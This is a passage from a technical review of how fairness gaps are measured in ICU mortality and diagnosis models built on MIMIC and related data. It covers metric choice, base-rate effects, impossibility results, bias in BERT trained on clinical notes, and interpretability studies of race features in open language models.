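Papers also differ on whether to keep the sign of a gap. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) and *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) both use the absolute difference, which hides which group is worse off. In the 2025 study, the unmodified model missed 25.1% of deaths among White patients, 19.3% among Black patients and 33.6% among others. The absolute gaps from White patients are 5.8 and 8.4 points, although the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among White patients and a larger share among the others. The study's prompting method also shows why a gap is hard to judge without both groups' values. It cut the White–Black gap to 0.5 points, but the share of deaths missed among White patients did not fall, and the share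 among Black patients rose to 24.8%.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts death in two groups of 1,000 patients with base rates of 10% and 15%, roughly the mortality of privately insured and Medicare patients in the benchmark. The model has 60% recall and 90% specificity in both groups. For simplicity, it gives only two scores, 0.46 to everyone it flags and 0.06 to everyone else. These are the death rates of flagged and unflagged patients when the groups are pooled.

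| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 150 | |
| Flagged: died / survived | 60 / 90 | 90 / 85 | |
| Not flagged: died / survived | 40 / 810 | 60 / 765 | |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Share flagged | 15.0% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| Precision | 40.0% | 51.4% | 11.4 points |
| Zero-one loss | 13.0% | 14.5% | 1.5 points |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
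| Precision-recall area | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | +2.0 points | −2.0 points | −4.0 points |

Recall, specificity and AUROC show no difference between the groups. But a flagged patient has a 40% chance of death in Group A and a 51% chance in Group B, so a doctor who interprets a flag the same way for everyone will misjudge the risk in both groups. The scores are right on average across all 2,000 patients, but too high for Group A and too low for Group B.

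The zero-one loss is the share of patients classified wrongly, so a rule that never flags anyone also does well on it here. In Group A, that rule would have a loss of 10%, which is lower than the model's.

### Which measures depend on the base rate?

Suppose that the base rate changes, but the spread of scores stays the same among patients who die and among survivors. Recall and specificity then stay the same, because recall involves only patients who die and specificity only survivors. AUROC does not change either, because it compares a random patient who dies with a random survivor. Every other measure in the table pools patients who die with survivors, so it changes with the base rate.

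McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove this for the two areas. Let p be the base rate and t the score of a random patient who dies. FPR(t) is the false positive rate with the threshold at t, F(t) is the share of all patients flagged there, and E is the average over patients who die. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

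The base rate appears in the second formula but not in the first. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 in any group, while its area under the precision-recall curve equals the group's base rate.

Röösli and colleagues instead say that base rates directly affect both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. This is loosely true of real groups, because a group with more deaths usually also has a different mix of patients, some easier to rank than others, and that can change AUROC. But they also say that the model should perform worse on White patients, who die more often than Black patients in their test data, and they take its better scores on White patients as evidence of unfairness. This is backwards for the precision-recall area, which a higher base rate raises. Their comparison of Medicaid with private insurance is sounder, because death rates in those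 two groups are nearly equal.

Base rates can also affect model selection, before any gap is measured. McDermott and colleagues show that choosing between models by their overall area under the precision-recall curve tends to favour the group with the higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting this way improved AUROC much more in the 5% group than in the 1% group, and in the more realistic version AUROC in the 1% group fell. Tests on four real datasets, one of them from MIMIC, gave mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar. Zhang and colleagues selected their MIMIC-III models by this measure, but the death rates of White and Black patients are much closer than 5% and 1%, so any such effect on the mortality task is probably small.

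*An Empirical Characterization* points out that a group's AUROC compares its patients only with each other. If a model added 0.2 to the score of every patient in Group B, the group's AUROC would not change, but its survivors would move above many patients in Group A who died. A cross-group version, sometimes called xAUC, addresses this by measuring the probability that a patient from one group who died scored higher than a survivor from any other group. It is more relevant than AUROC when all patients compete for the same beds.

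### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

When base rates differ between groups, no model can close the gap on every measure. In the worked example, even a perfect model would have a parity gap, because it would flag exactly the patients who die, 10% of Group A and 15% of Group B. It would close the other gaps in the table, but a model that makes mistakes cannot close all of those either.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this for flags, using scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The four counts in any group are tied together by

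FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. If the hospital in the example required 40% precision and 60% recall in Group B as well, the model would flag 135 of the group's survivors instead of 85, and specificity would fall from 90% to 84%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the corresponding result for risk scores, without any threshold. They ask for three things:

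- calibration within each group, so that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 die
- the same average score, in both groups, for patients who die
- the same average score, in both groups, for survivors

The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of patients who die and x the average score of survivors. The average score of the whole group is then py + (1 − p)x. Calibration makes this equal to p, which rearranges to

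x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. The argument requires only calibration-in-the-large, the weakest form of calibration.

In the worked example, the average score is 0.30 for patients who die and 0.10 for survivors in both groups, so the model meets the last two conditions but fails the first. Recalibrating the model separately for each group would give scores of 0.40 and 0.05 in Group A and 0.51 and 0.07 in Group B. Each score would then be accurate, but the average score for patients who die would be 0.26 in Group A and 0.34 in Group B.

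Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that approximate equality runs into the same problem, but the conflict is larger when the base rates are further apart. It hardly matters between women and men in the benchmark, whose death rates are nearly equal, but it does matter between patients with Medicare and those with private insurance. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) examines a weaker requirement, that only a weighted sum of the two error rates should match across groups, and finds that even this is hard to combine with calibration.

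The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns scores, so it does not rule out equal error rates in the decisions based on them. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can sometimes lead a rational decision-maker to such decisions, though they will generally not be the most accurate ones available.

### A gap in the best possible model

Real groups rarely differ in base rate alone. Suppose that every intensive care patient had either a 60% or a 5% risk of death, and that a model assigned each patient the correct risk. Of two groups of 1,000 patients, one contains 100 high-risk patients and the other contains 200. The model flags every high-risk patient and no one else.

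In the first group, the model correctly predicts 60 of 105 deaths, a recall of 57%. In the second, it correctly predicts 120 of 160, or 75%. Recall differs by 18 points even though no model could have estimated these patients' risks better and this one treats patients with the same risk identically.

This is the main argument of *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025). If sickness is distributed differently across groups, even the best possible model will usually perform differently across them, so equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness. The paper suggests also comparing groups after reweighting patients so that, for instance, the measurements have the same distribution in each group. In the example above, the gap would then disappear.

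Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a bad model that ignores group membership can pass the reweighted comparison as easily as a good one, provided that the same measurements imply the same risk in every group. Their argument also assumes that the data represent the patients fairly. If one group arrives sicker because it had worse care beforehand, the gap reflects an injustice even though the model may not be at fault.

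### More than two groups

With five ethnic groups there are ten possible pairs, and studies reduce them in different ways.

*An Empirical Characterization* compares each group with the average of all patients. This makes large groups look close to average, because they make up most of it. If a group accounts for a share w of the deaths, the difference between its recall and overall recall is (1 − w) times the difference between its recall and everyone else's. White patients account for about 69% of deaths in the mortality task, so if their recall were 10 points above everyone else's, it would be only about 3 points above overall recall. Black patients account for under 7% of deaths, so for them the two comparisons give almost the same result.

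Comparing each group with everyone else avoids this problem. Another option is to compare each group with a fixed reference group, usually White patients, as in the study of case-based prompting. This makes the results easy to read but leaves out comparisons between the other groups, such as Black and Asian patients.

Zhang and colleagues compare each group with whichever other group differs from it most, on the grounds that healthcare calls for the most cautious definition. For group j, with c_j flagged patients out of n_j, the parity gap is

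c_j / n_j − c_i / n_i

where i is the group that makes the absolute difference largest. They treat recall and specificity in a similar way.

The rule gives odd results for groups in the middle. If three groups have recalls of 50%, 64% and 80%, the middle group's gap is −16 points, because 64% is further from 80% than from 50%. If its recall rises to 66%, its gap becomes +16, so a two-point improvement moves the group from clearly disadvantaged to clearly favoured. Picking the largest of several differences also exaggerates gaps that are due to chance.

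All these rules compare groups by one attribute at a time. Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, also split MIMIC-IV patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance together, which gives 30 combinations. Their model's recall was 81% for all Black patients, 94% for Black women on Medicare and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 40% is based on only five deaths, of which the model predicted two. Half of the 30 combinations had five deaths or fewer.

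### Which measure matters in intensive care?

Zhang and colleagues prioritize recall because they expect hospitals to use these models for diagnosis, where a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm. They add that a useless model that never flags anyone has perfect specificity in every group, and so no specificity gap. But the same model also has no recall gap, since its recall is zero in every group.

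The better argument for recall is that a flag in a hospital normally brings extra attention, so the harm falls on patients who needed it and didn't get it. In Chouldechova's setting, a high score can bring a harsher penalty, so the people flagged wrongly have the most to lose. The same could be true in a hospital if mortality models were used for triage during a pandemic, a possible use that Röösli and colleagues mention. If doctors gave scarce beds to patients with better prospects, a patient wrongly predicted to die could be denied one.

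Few researchers defend equal flagging rates in clinical prediction. Chouldechova thinks they suit hiring and admissions, where the law may require similar proportions from each group. Zhang and colleagues report the parity gap mainly for comparison with other fields and call the criterion problematic in healthcare. In the worked example, the hospital could equalize the rates by reducing Group B to 150 flags, but it would have to ignore 25 flagged patients, about 13 of whom would die. It could instead raise Group A to 175 flags, but it would be flagging 25 more patients whose risk of death is about 5%.

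Still, one advantage of the parity gap is that it doesn't rely on the recorded outcome. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, billing codes will be missing too, and a model that repeats the error can have excellent recall against the codes that were recorded. A low flagging rate for that group might at least prompt someone to investigate. This advantage matters more for the phenotype task than for mortality, because hospitals seldom fail to record a death on the ward.

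Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, focus on calibration, though they say the choice of measure depends on the clinical use. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.3 corresponds to different risks in different groups, doctors have a reason to treat patients with the same score differently according to group. Chen and colleagues object to making error rates match by changing some predictions at random, which they consider unjustifiable when the prediction measures how ill someone is.

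Calibration seems the natural first check for a tool that shows doctors a number, as do recall and precision for an alarm, measured at the threshold the hospital will use. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it gives little information about which patients a model misses. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), which evaluated models on MIMIC-IV, judged its mortality models generally fair, with AUROC gaps of at most 0.08 across the attributes it tested.

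Noman and colleagues show how much such a verdict can depend on the measure. They trained a mortality model on 17,883 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 4,400 stays with 494 deaths. They compared several ways of making it fairer, including reweighting, which makes some training patients count more than others. The reweighted model had high accuracy, a high AUROC and a false positive rate near zero in every ethnic, sex and insurance group, so anyone judging by those measures would have chosen it.

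At a threshold of 0.5, this model's median recall was only about 15% to 45%, depending on the ethnic group, compared with 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods. It produced very few false alarms because it rarely raised an alarm at all.

The high AUROC suggests that it still ranked patients well but that its scores were too low for that threshold. If so, a lower threshold would catch many of the missed deaths but cause more false alarms, and the comparison could change again. Noman and colleagues decline to name a best method, saying that this would require a clinically meaningful threshold or an explicit weight for each kind of error.

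## What differences appear in models that read clinical notes?

The benchmark's 17 measurements leave out ethnicity, sex and payer, but clinical notes often reveal them. A note may open with "72 yo F" or mention an interpreter. A model that reads notes can therefore use group membership even without the demographic fields. Staff also choose what to write down, and their choices may differ between patients who are equally ill.

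The main studies of this kind on MIMIC-III date from 2018 to 2020, so their results describe models built with older methods.

### Mortality predicted from word counts

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, predicted in-hospital death from the notes of 25,879 ICU stays longer than 48 hours. They excluded discharge summaries, which often reveal the outcome. Their logistic regression used the 5,000 most frequent words, with more weight on words common in one patient's notes but rare in others'. It reached an AUROC of 0.84, and adding age, race, sex and insurance raised this only to 0.85.

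The researchers trained on a random 80% of the data, tested on the rest, repeated this 50 times and compared error rates (zero-one loss) between groups. The same article also analyses readmission to a psychiatric unit within 30 days, using 4,214 notes from 3,202 patients at a New England hospital between 2011 and 2015, not MIMIC-III data.

| | ICU mortality (MIMIC-III) | Psychiatric readmission (other data) |
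|---|---|---|
| Race | "Other" highest error, Hispanic lowest; significant | Black highest error; not significant |
| Sex | Women higher; significant | Women higher; not significant |
| Payer | Public much higher than private; significant | Private higher than public; significant |

The ICU result for race comes from the earlier study by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, which used the same patients and found that White patients did not have the lowest error. For sex and payer, the 2019 article charts the error rates and their 95% intervals without giving the values. The intervals do not overlap, but they may be too narrow because each stay appears in about ten of the 50 test sets, so the 50 results are not independent.

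The choice of measure is a bigger problem, because zero-one loss tends to rise with a group's base rate. In the benchmark data, 14.7% of stays covered by Medicare or Medicaid ended in death, compared with 10.2% of those covered by private insurance. A model that predicted survival for every patient would therefore have an error rate 4.5 points higher for Medicare and Medicaid stays, a gap in the same direction as the one Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi found. The death rates for women and men are 13.5% and 13.0%, so the base rate could explain only about half a point of the gap between the sexes.

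The psychiatric data also fit this explanation, since privately insured patients had both the higher readmission rate and the higher error. The results contradict a different explanation that the article suggests, which is that notes capture patients better in the group that uses a setting more regularly. That group is publicly insured patients in the ICU and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital, and in each setting it had the higher error.

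The article also compares the content of ICU notes across patient groups, using a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to sort the notes into 50 topics. Kidney problems scored 0.061 for Black patients and 0.015 for White patients. Hispanic patients had the highest score for liver disease (0.034), and Asian patients had the highest for cancer (0.036). Substance use scored 0.027 for men and 0.011 for women. The groups were in intensive care for different reasons, and outcomes are probably harder to predict for some of those illnesses than for others.

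### A language model and 57 tasks

Zhang and colleagues replaced word counts with BERT, a type of language model that learns by guessing hidden words from the words around them. They started with SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes. They then kept its weights fixed and used it to turn each note into a list of numbers. A small neural network made the prediction from these numbers, along with the patient's age and three standard severity scores.

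BERT can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so they cut longer notes into pieces and scored each piece. For n pieces, the final score is

(P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

where P_max is the highest score, P_mean is the average and c is a constant chosen for each task. The more pieces there are, the more the average counts.

There were 57 tasks:

- in-hospital mortality, from nursing and physician notes in the first 48 hours (15,892 records)
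- 28 diagnosis tasks using notes from the whole stay, including discharge summaries (30,598 records)
- the same 28 diagnosis tasks using one early note (16,689 records)

The 28 are the benchmark's 25 conditions plus "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease". They overlap heavily, so 57 tasks provide much less evidence than 57 separate experiments would. They also vary in difficulty. With all notes, the AUROC for stroke and related disease was 0.94, perhaps because discharge summaries often name the diagnosis. With one early note, it was 0.84 for stroke and related disease and 0.56, barely better than guessing, for pleurisy and related lung problems.

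For each task, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the test set and counted a gap as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. The table gives the number of tasks with a significant gap, converted from the percentages they report, and, in brackets, how many of those favoured the group named. Having a higher share of patients flagged counts as favourable. For ethnicity and payer, each group is compared with whichever other group differs most from it.

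| Group | Recall | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (8) | 20 (16) | 25 (9) |
| English speakers | 7 (2) | 9 (8) | 17 (2) |
| White | 4 (3) | 12 (2) | 22 (18) |
| Black | 5 (1) | 11 (2) | 18 (13) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0) | 20 (20) | 18 (0) |
| Asian | 8 (5) | 8 (4) | 7 (7) |
| Other ethnicity | 10 (0) | 9 (9) | 8 (0) |
| Medicare | 33 (28) | 48 (3) | 51 (47) |
| Private insurance | 15 (1) | 40 (39) | 41 (1) |
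| Medicaid | 20 (4) | 30 (25) | 31 (6) |

These counts depend partly on group size, so they don't rank the groups by how poorly the model performs for them. A significance test can detect a small gap in a large group but miss a larger gap in a small one. This is probably part of the reason payer, with its large Medicare and private groups, has many more significant gaps than ethnicity.

### Do the gaps favour the majority?

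Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recall gaps favour the majority group for every attribute except language. Their abstract makes the same claim for language, although only two of the seven recall gaps for language favour English speakers. The table clearly supports their conclusion for payer, where Medicare, the largest group, is favoured in 28 of 33 tasks.

The evidence for a sex disparity is weak. Eight of 13 gaps (62%) favour men, but a fair coin gives at least eight heads in 13 tosses about 29% of the time. For ethnicity, recall was worse for Hispanic patients and for the "other" group, which was not ahead in any task. White patients have a significant recall gap in only four tasks and are ahead in three, while Asian patients, the smallest group, are ahead in five.

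Some gaps will be significant by chance when there are 57 tasks, so the appendix repeats the count with a correction for multiple tests. All seven recall gaps for Hispanic patients and all ten for the "other" group remain significant, and in each one recall is lower for that group. The number of significant gaps falls from four to zero for White patients, from five to two for Black patients, and from 13 to six for sex.

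The corrected table has its own problems, though. The number of Medicare recall gaps rises from 33 to 35, but this kind of correction cannot add gaps if it starts from the same tests. The table also lists 23 gaps in the share flagged, 67% of them favouring men, while the main table has only nine such gaps in total.

Another appendix table swaps the columns for men and women. It lists coronary heart disease in 25.8% of men and 38.0% of women, but 56% of the sample is male, so the overall figure of 32.7% is possible only if those two percentages are reversed. There is no evidence that this mistake affected the gap calculations, but it is a reason to be careful about concluding which sex the model favoured.

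Specificity shows the opposite pattern from recall. Medicare patients do worse on specificity in 45 of 48 tasks, and White patients do worse in 10 of 12. Privately insured patients do better in 39 of 40, and Hispanic patients do better in all 20. Judged by false alarms, the model would appear to mostly disadvantage the majority.

Both patterns can arise when groups whose scores differ share one decision threshold. Zhang and colleagues used a single threshold per task, chosen to balance precision and recall on the validation data. If a group's scores are generally higher, the model flags more of the group's sick patients and more of its healthy ones. Medicare patients are mostly older and age was an input to the model, so higher scores are to be expected. Hispanic patients show the reverse, with fewer flags, lower recall and higher specificity. Such gaps can arise even if the model ranks patients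 equally well in every group.

Black patients are the exception. The model flags them more often in 13 of 18 tasks, but they have lower specificity in nine of 11 and lower recall in four of five. A shift in scores can't lower both in the same task. If the same tasks have both gaps, the model is worse at separating sick from healthy patients when they are Black, which would be a more serious fault than a badly placed threshold. The evidence for this is tentative, because the counts don't show whether the same tasks have both gaps, and only two of the recall gaps remain significant after the correction.

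Zhang and colleagues offer other explanations. Women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, and Black and Hispanic patients may use health care less. They didn't test either idea, and they say that separating unwanted bias from real medical differences is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

### The fill-in-the-blank test

The 57 tasks measure predictions. Zhang and colleagues also tested which associations the language model itself had learned, using sentences such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction" ("hx" is short for history). They measured how probable the model found male and female words in the blank. Some words are likely in any sentence, so the score compares this probability with a baseline:

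score = log(p / p_baseline)

A positive score means the context makes the word more likely. They repeated this for eight topics, each with 256 to 18,000 sentences, and tested whether the male and female scores differed.

| Topic | SciBERT: male / female | After training on notes: male / female | Men among patients with the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.02 / −0.52* | 57.4% |
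| Heart disease | 0.20 / 0.33* | 0.26 / −0.35* | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.21 / −0.87* | 56.3% |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 0.07 / 0.03 | −0.64 / −1.36* | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | 1.30 / 2.13 | −0.08 / 0.11 | 56.9% |
| HIV | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.62 / −1.25* | 64.6% |
| High blood pressure | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.44 / −0.40* | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.41 / −0.16* | 0.08 / −0.26* | 48.4% |

(An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two scores.)

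Before training on the notes, the model favored female words for seven of the eight topics, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. After training, it favored male words by a statistically significant margin for seven. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the notes, where most of these topics occur more often in men.

That explanation works for HIV, but not for the list as a whole. About 56% of MIMIC-III's adults are men. Diabetes and high blood pressure have the same share of men, so they are no more typical of men than of women. Mental illness is more common among the women, yet the model still favors male words for it. The model seems to favor male words in clinical sentences in general, a bias the baseline was supposed to remove.

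The asterisks mark statistical significance, but the thousands of sentences are small variations on a few templates, so significance here means only that the preference is consistent across similar wordings. The test doesn't show that the preference affects any patient's prediction. The best-known example in *Hurtful Words*, in which changing a patient's race changes the suggested course of action, is also an illustration, and it comes from SciBERT before any training on MIMIC-III notes.

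### Hiding sex from the model

Zhang and colleagues then used adversarial training to try to remove information about sex from BERT. As BERT learned from the notes, they trained a second network to predict the patient's sex from the numbers BERT produced. They also adjusted BERT to make those predictions less accurate.

| | Original | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Significant recall gaps (favouring men) | 13 (8) | 9 (5) |
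| Significant specificity gaps (favouring men) | 20 (16) | 20 (14) |
| Significant gaps in share flagged (favouring men) | 25 (9) | 25 (9) |
| AUROC for guessing sex from BERT's numbers | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AUROC for in-hospital mortality | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The method largely failed to hide the patient's sex. The second network could no longer predict it, but a new network trained afterwards could do so nearly as well as before. The fall from 13 recall gaps to nine is therefore hard to attribute to the method. It may just reflect variation between training runs, a possibility that Amir and colleagues later examined by repeating the study with 100 random seeds.

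Versions meant to hide other attributes did no better. When the model hid payer, the number of recall gaps rose from 33 to 34 for Medicare and fell from 20 to 16 for Medicaid, but all 16 now disadvantaged Medicaid patients.

Removing every trace of sex from BERT's numbers might not have helped either. Predictions based on them would then satisfy demographic parity, meaning they would flag men and women at equal rates, but Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that pursuing this goal in healthcare might create more bias elsewhere.

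### Notes combined with measurements

A hospital normally has both notes and measurements, so a gap in a notes-only model might shrink once vital signs are added. In *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020) tested this with three models: an LSTM for the benchmark's 17 measurements, a neural network for the notes, and a logistic regression that combined their scores.

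| Model | Mortality AUROC | Mortality precision-recall area | Average AUROC, 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only (Harutyunyan and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.515 | 0.776 |
| Notes only | 0.841 | 0.489 | 0.771 |
| Combined | 0.886 | 0.582 | 0.829 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable, because the other two exclude patients without usable notes. Even so, combining the sources clearly improved prediction. It did not clearly improve fairness. In the one diagnosis task they show in detail, the difference in recall between the best and worst ethnic groups stayed about the same. (They call this task lipid disorders, but 42% of its training patients are positive, which fits high blood pressure much better.)

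One of the two remedies tested adjusts the finished predictions, using different and partly random thresholds for each group, to make recall and specificity as equal as possible across groups. This generally narrowed the gaps but made the predictions noticeably worse. For mortality by payer, performance dropped by a large amount, and the recall gap grew in the measurements-only model.

The other remedy changes how the notes model represents words. The model stores each word as a vector, and Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used sets of words such as "black", "caucasian", "asian" and "latino" to find the directions in which the vectors vary with race. They then removed the part of every word's vector that lay along those directions. In the diagnosis task, the change narrowed the gaps and improved AUROC, but they stress that it did not do so consistently. In the mortality task, it slightly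 widened the recall gap between payers and lowered the combined model's AUROC from 0.886 to 0.870. This poor result is not surprising, because they had used the race directions as a substitute for insurance.

This study measures each gap as the difference between the best and worst groups, so a few predictions in a small group can change it substantially. The mortality test set has only 60 Asian patients and 33 self-pay patients. At the overall death rate, about four of the 33 self-pay patients would have died, so correctly predicting one more of those deaths would raise the group's recall by about 25 percentage points.

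### Larger language models

BERT is far smaller than the language models of late 2026. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison in *Hurtful Words* with these newer models to measure how well they make predictions from MIMIC-III notes for each ethnic group, sex or type of insurance. PhysioNet's limits on sending notes to online services probably discourage such work, and many researchers have moved to MIMIC-IV.

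Like the case-based prompting study described earlier, *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) used MIMIC-IV. It found that Asian patients fared worst in most of its models, including a small fine-tuned Llama model. Tests of the newest commercial models tend to use invented cases instead. For instance, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) changes only the race and sex in written descriptions of patients in pain. This isolates the effect of these labels, but it can't show whether a model misses more deaths or diagnoses in one group of real patients.

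The closest recent work on MIMIC-III, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), examines what models infer about race. Ahsan and Wallace gave discharge summaries of Black and White patients to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to look for the features that best predicted the patient's recorded race.

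Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, but a single feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to the words "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Such a model could therefore still infer race if explicit mentions of it were deleted from the notes.

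The follow-up experiments used summaries from MIMIC-IV. When Ahsan and Wallace artificially strengthened this feature, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason. The size of the effect is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention partly by how often it produced a "yes".

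In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had earlier made a similar intervention in another open model, OLMo-7B. They found that information about sex was concentrated in a few places inside the model, while information about race was more spread out. Changing the model's internal signal for sex could alter its answer about a patient's risk of depression.

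In a more realistic test, Ahsan and Wallace left the models unchanged and added "African-American" or "white" to otherwise identical summaries. Stating that the patient was Black raised the odds of a "yes" by about 16% for cocaine abuse, 20% for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 67% for uterine fibroids. Switching off the race-related features barely changed these differences. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better for high blood pressure in pregnancy and fibroids, but for cocaine abuse the model overcorrected and became more likely to say "yes" for White patients.

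## What differences appear in models that use vital signs and laboratory tests?

Vital signs carry some information about a patient's race, which would remain even if every mention of race were deleted from the notes. *Bias in vital signs?* used 10,763 admissions from the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which covers 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Its models distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.74 using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, even after the researchers had matched the groups by age, sex, diagnosis and severity. The benchmark's mortality model could therefore still learn to treat Black and White patients differently, although it never receives the ethnicity field.

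### One model at two hospitals

Röösli and colleagues first trained that model on MIMIC-III and tested it on the benchmark's test patients. They then applied it, unchanged, to 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford between November 2014 and July 2019. Finally, they retrained it on Stanford stays and tested it on others they had held back.

Stanford's patients are more diverse than Boston's. About 53% of Stanford stays are for White patients, 16% for Hispanic patients, 14% for Asian patients and 5.5% for Black patients. The death rate is lower at Stanford (10.2%) than in Boston (13.2%). The missing measurements also differ. Stanford has no capillary refill data, and breathing rate is missing for 13.7% of its stays, compared with 1.3% in Boston.

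| | Death rate in test data | AUROC (95% interval) | Precision-recall area | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston model, Boston patients | 11.56% | 0.861 (0.842–0.879) | 0.499 (0.452–0.546) | 0.255 (0.211–0.299) | 0.618 |
| Boston model, Stanford patients | 10.18% | 0.827 (0.810–0.843) | 0.408 (0.372–0.446) | 0.186 (0.156–0.216) | 0.658 |
| Stanford model, Stanford patients | 10.19% | 0.872 (0.839–0.904) | 0.500 (0.403–0.601) | 0.184 (0.112–0.265) | 0.783 |

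The AUROC fell by 0.034 when the model moved to Stanford, and the two intervals barely overlap, so the model probably ranked Stanford's patients less well, although Röösli and colleagues describe the AUROC as stable. Retraining brought the AUROC back up but left recall below one in five. The retrained model's figures imply that it flagged only about 23 of some 960 test stays. Those flagged stays included 18 of the 98 deaths.

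Such low recall is due in large part to the threshold of 0.5. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, a study of resampling, trained a similar network on the same MIMIC-III task. That network also had an AUROC of 0.86, but it caught 60.9% of deaths, with a precision of 0.40. It ranked patients about as well as the first network but flagged many more of them as likely to die.

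### The groups at each stage

Röösli and colleagues compare groups by AUROC and area under the precision-recall curve. They don't report recall by group, so we can't tell from their study whether the model misses a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among White patients. The table below summarizes their comparisons. Its death counts are estimates, calculated by multiplying each group's share of stays by the size of the test set and the group's death rate.

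| | Boston model, Boston patients | Boston model, Stanford patients | Stanford model, Stanford patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with White | Worse | Worse | Much worse |
| *Deaths among Black patients* | *30* | *33* | *4* |
| Medicaid compared with private | Worse | No meaningful difference | Worse |
| *Deaths among Medicaid patients* | *24* | *104* | *15* |
| Hispanic compared with White | Better | Slightly better | About the same |
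| *Deaths among Hispanic patients* | *8* | *116* | *17* |
| Women compared with men | No notable difference | No notable difference | Better |

The Medicaid gap appeared in the two stages with few Medicaid deaths but not in the stage with about a hundred. A real difference could produce this pattern if something about Boston's Medicaid patients made their outcomes hard to predict and something about retraining recreated the problem at Stanford, but chance is the simpler explanation.

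The gap between Black and White patients is more persistent, but the results from the three stages are not independent. The retrained model was tested on a subset of the Stanford patients used to test the Boston model. The evidence therefore consists of about 30 deaths in Boston and 33 at Stanford. Roughly four of the Stanford deaths were counted again after retraining, and the "much worse" result comes from those four.

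Röösli and colleagues plot a 95% interval for each group, from 10,000 bootstrap samples, but do not print the group values. They call both the Black–White gap and the Medicaid–private gap significant without describing a test of either difference. The overall results give a rough idea of how large a gap would have to be to stand out from chance. In Boston, 374 deaths gave an AUROC interval of about ±0.02. Intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of deaths, so 30 deaths would give about ±0.07 and four deaths nearly ±0.2. The AUROC gap between Black and White patients in Boston would therefore have to be about 0.07, and much larger in the last stage. The gap between Medicaid and private insurance in Boston would have to be around 0.08.

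### Should a lower death rate have helped Black patients?

In Boston, the model made better predictions for White patients than for Black patients, although a higher proportion of White patients died (11.3% of those tested, against 9.7%). Röösli and colleagues consider this a fault in the model because they expect a higher death rate to make prediction harder.

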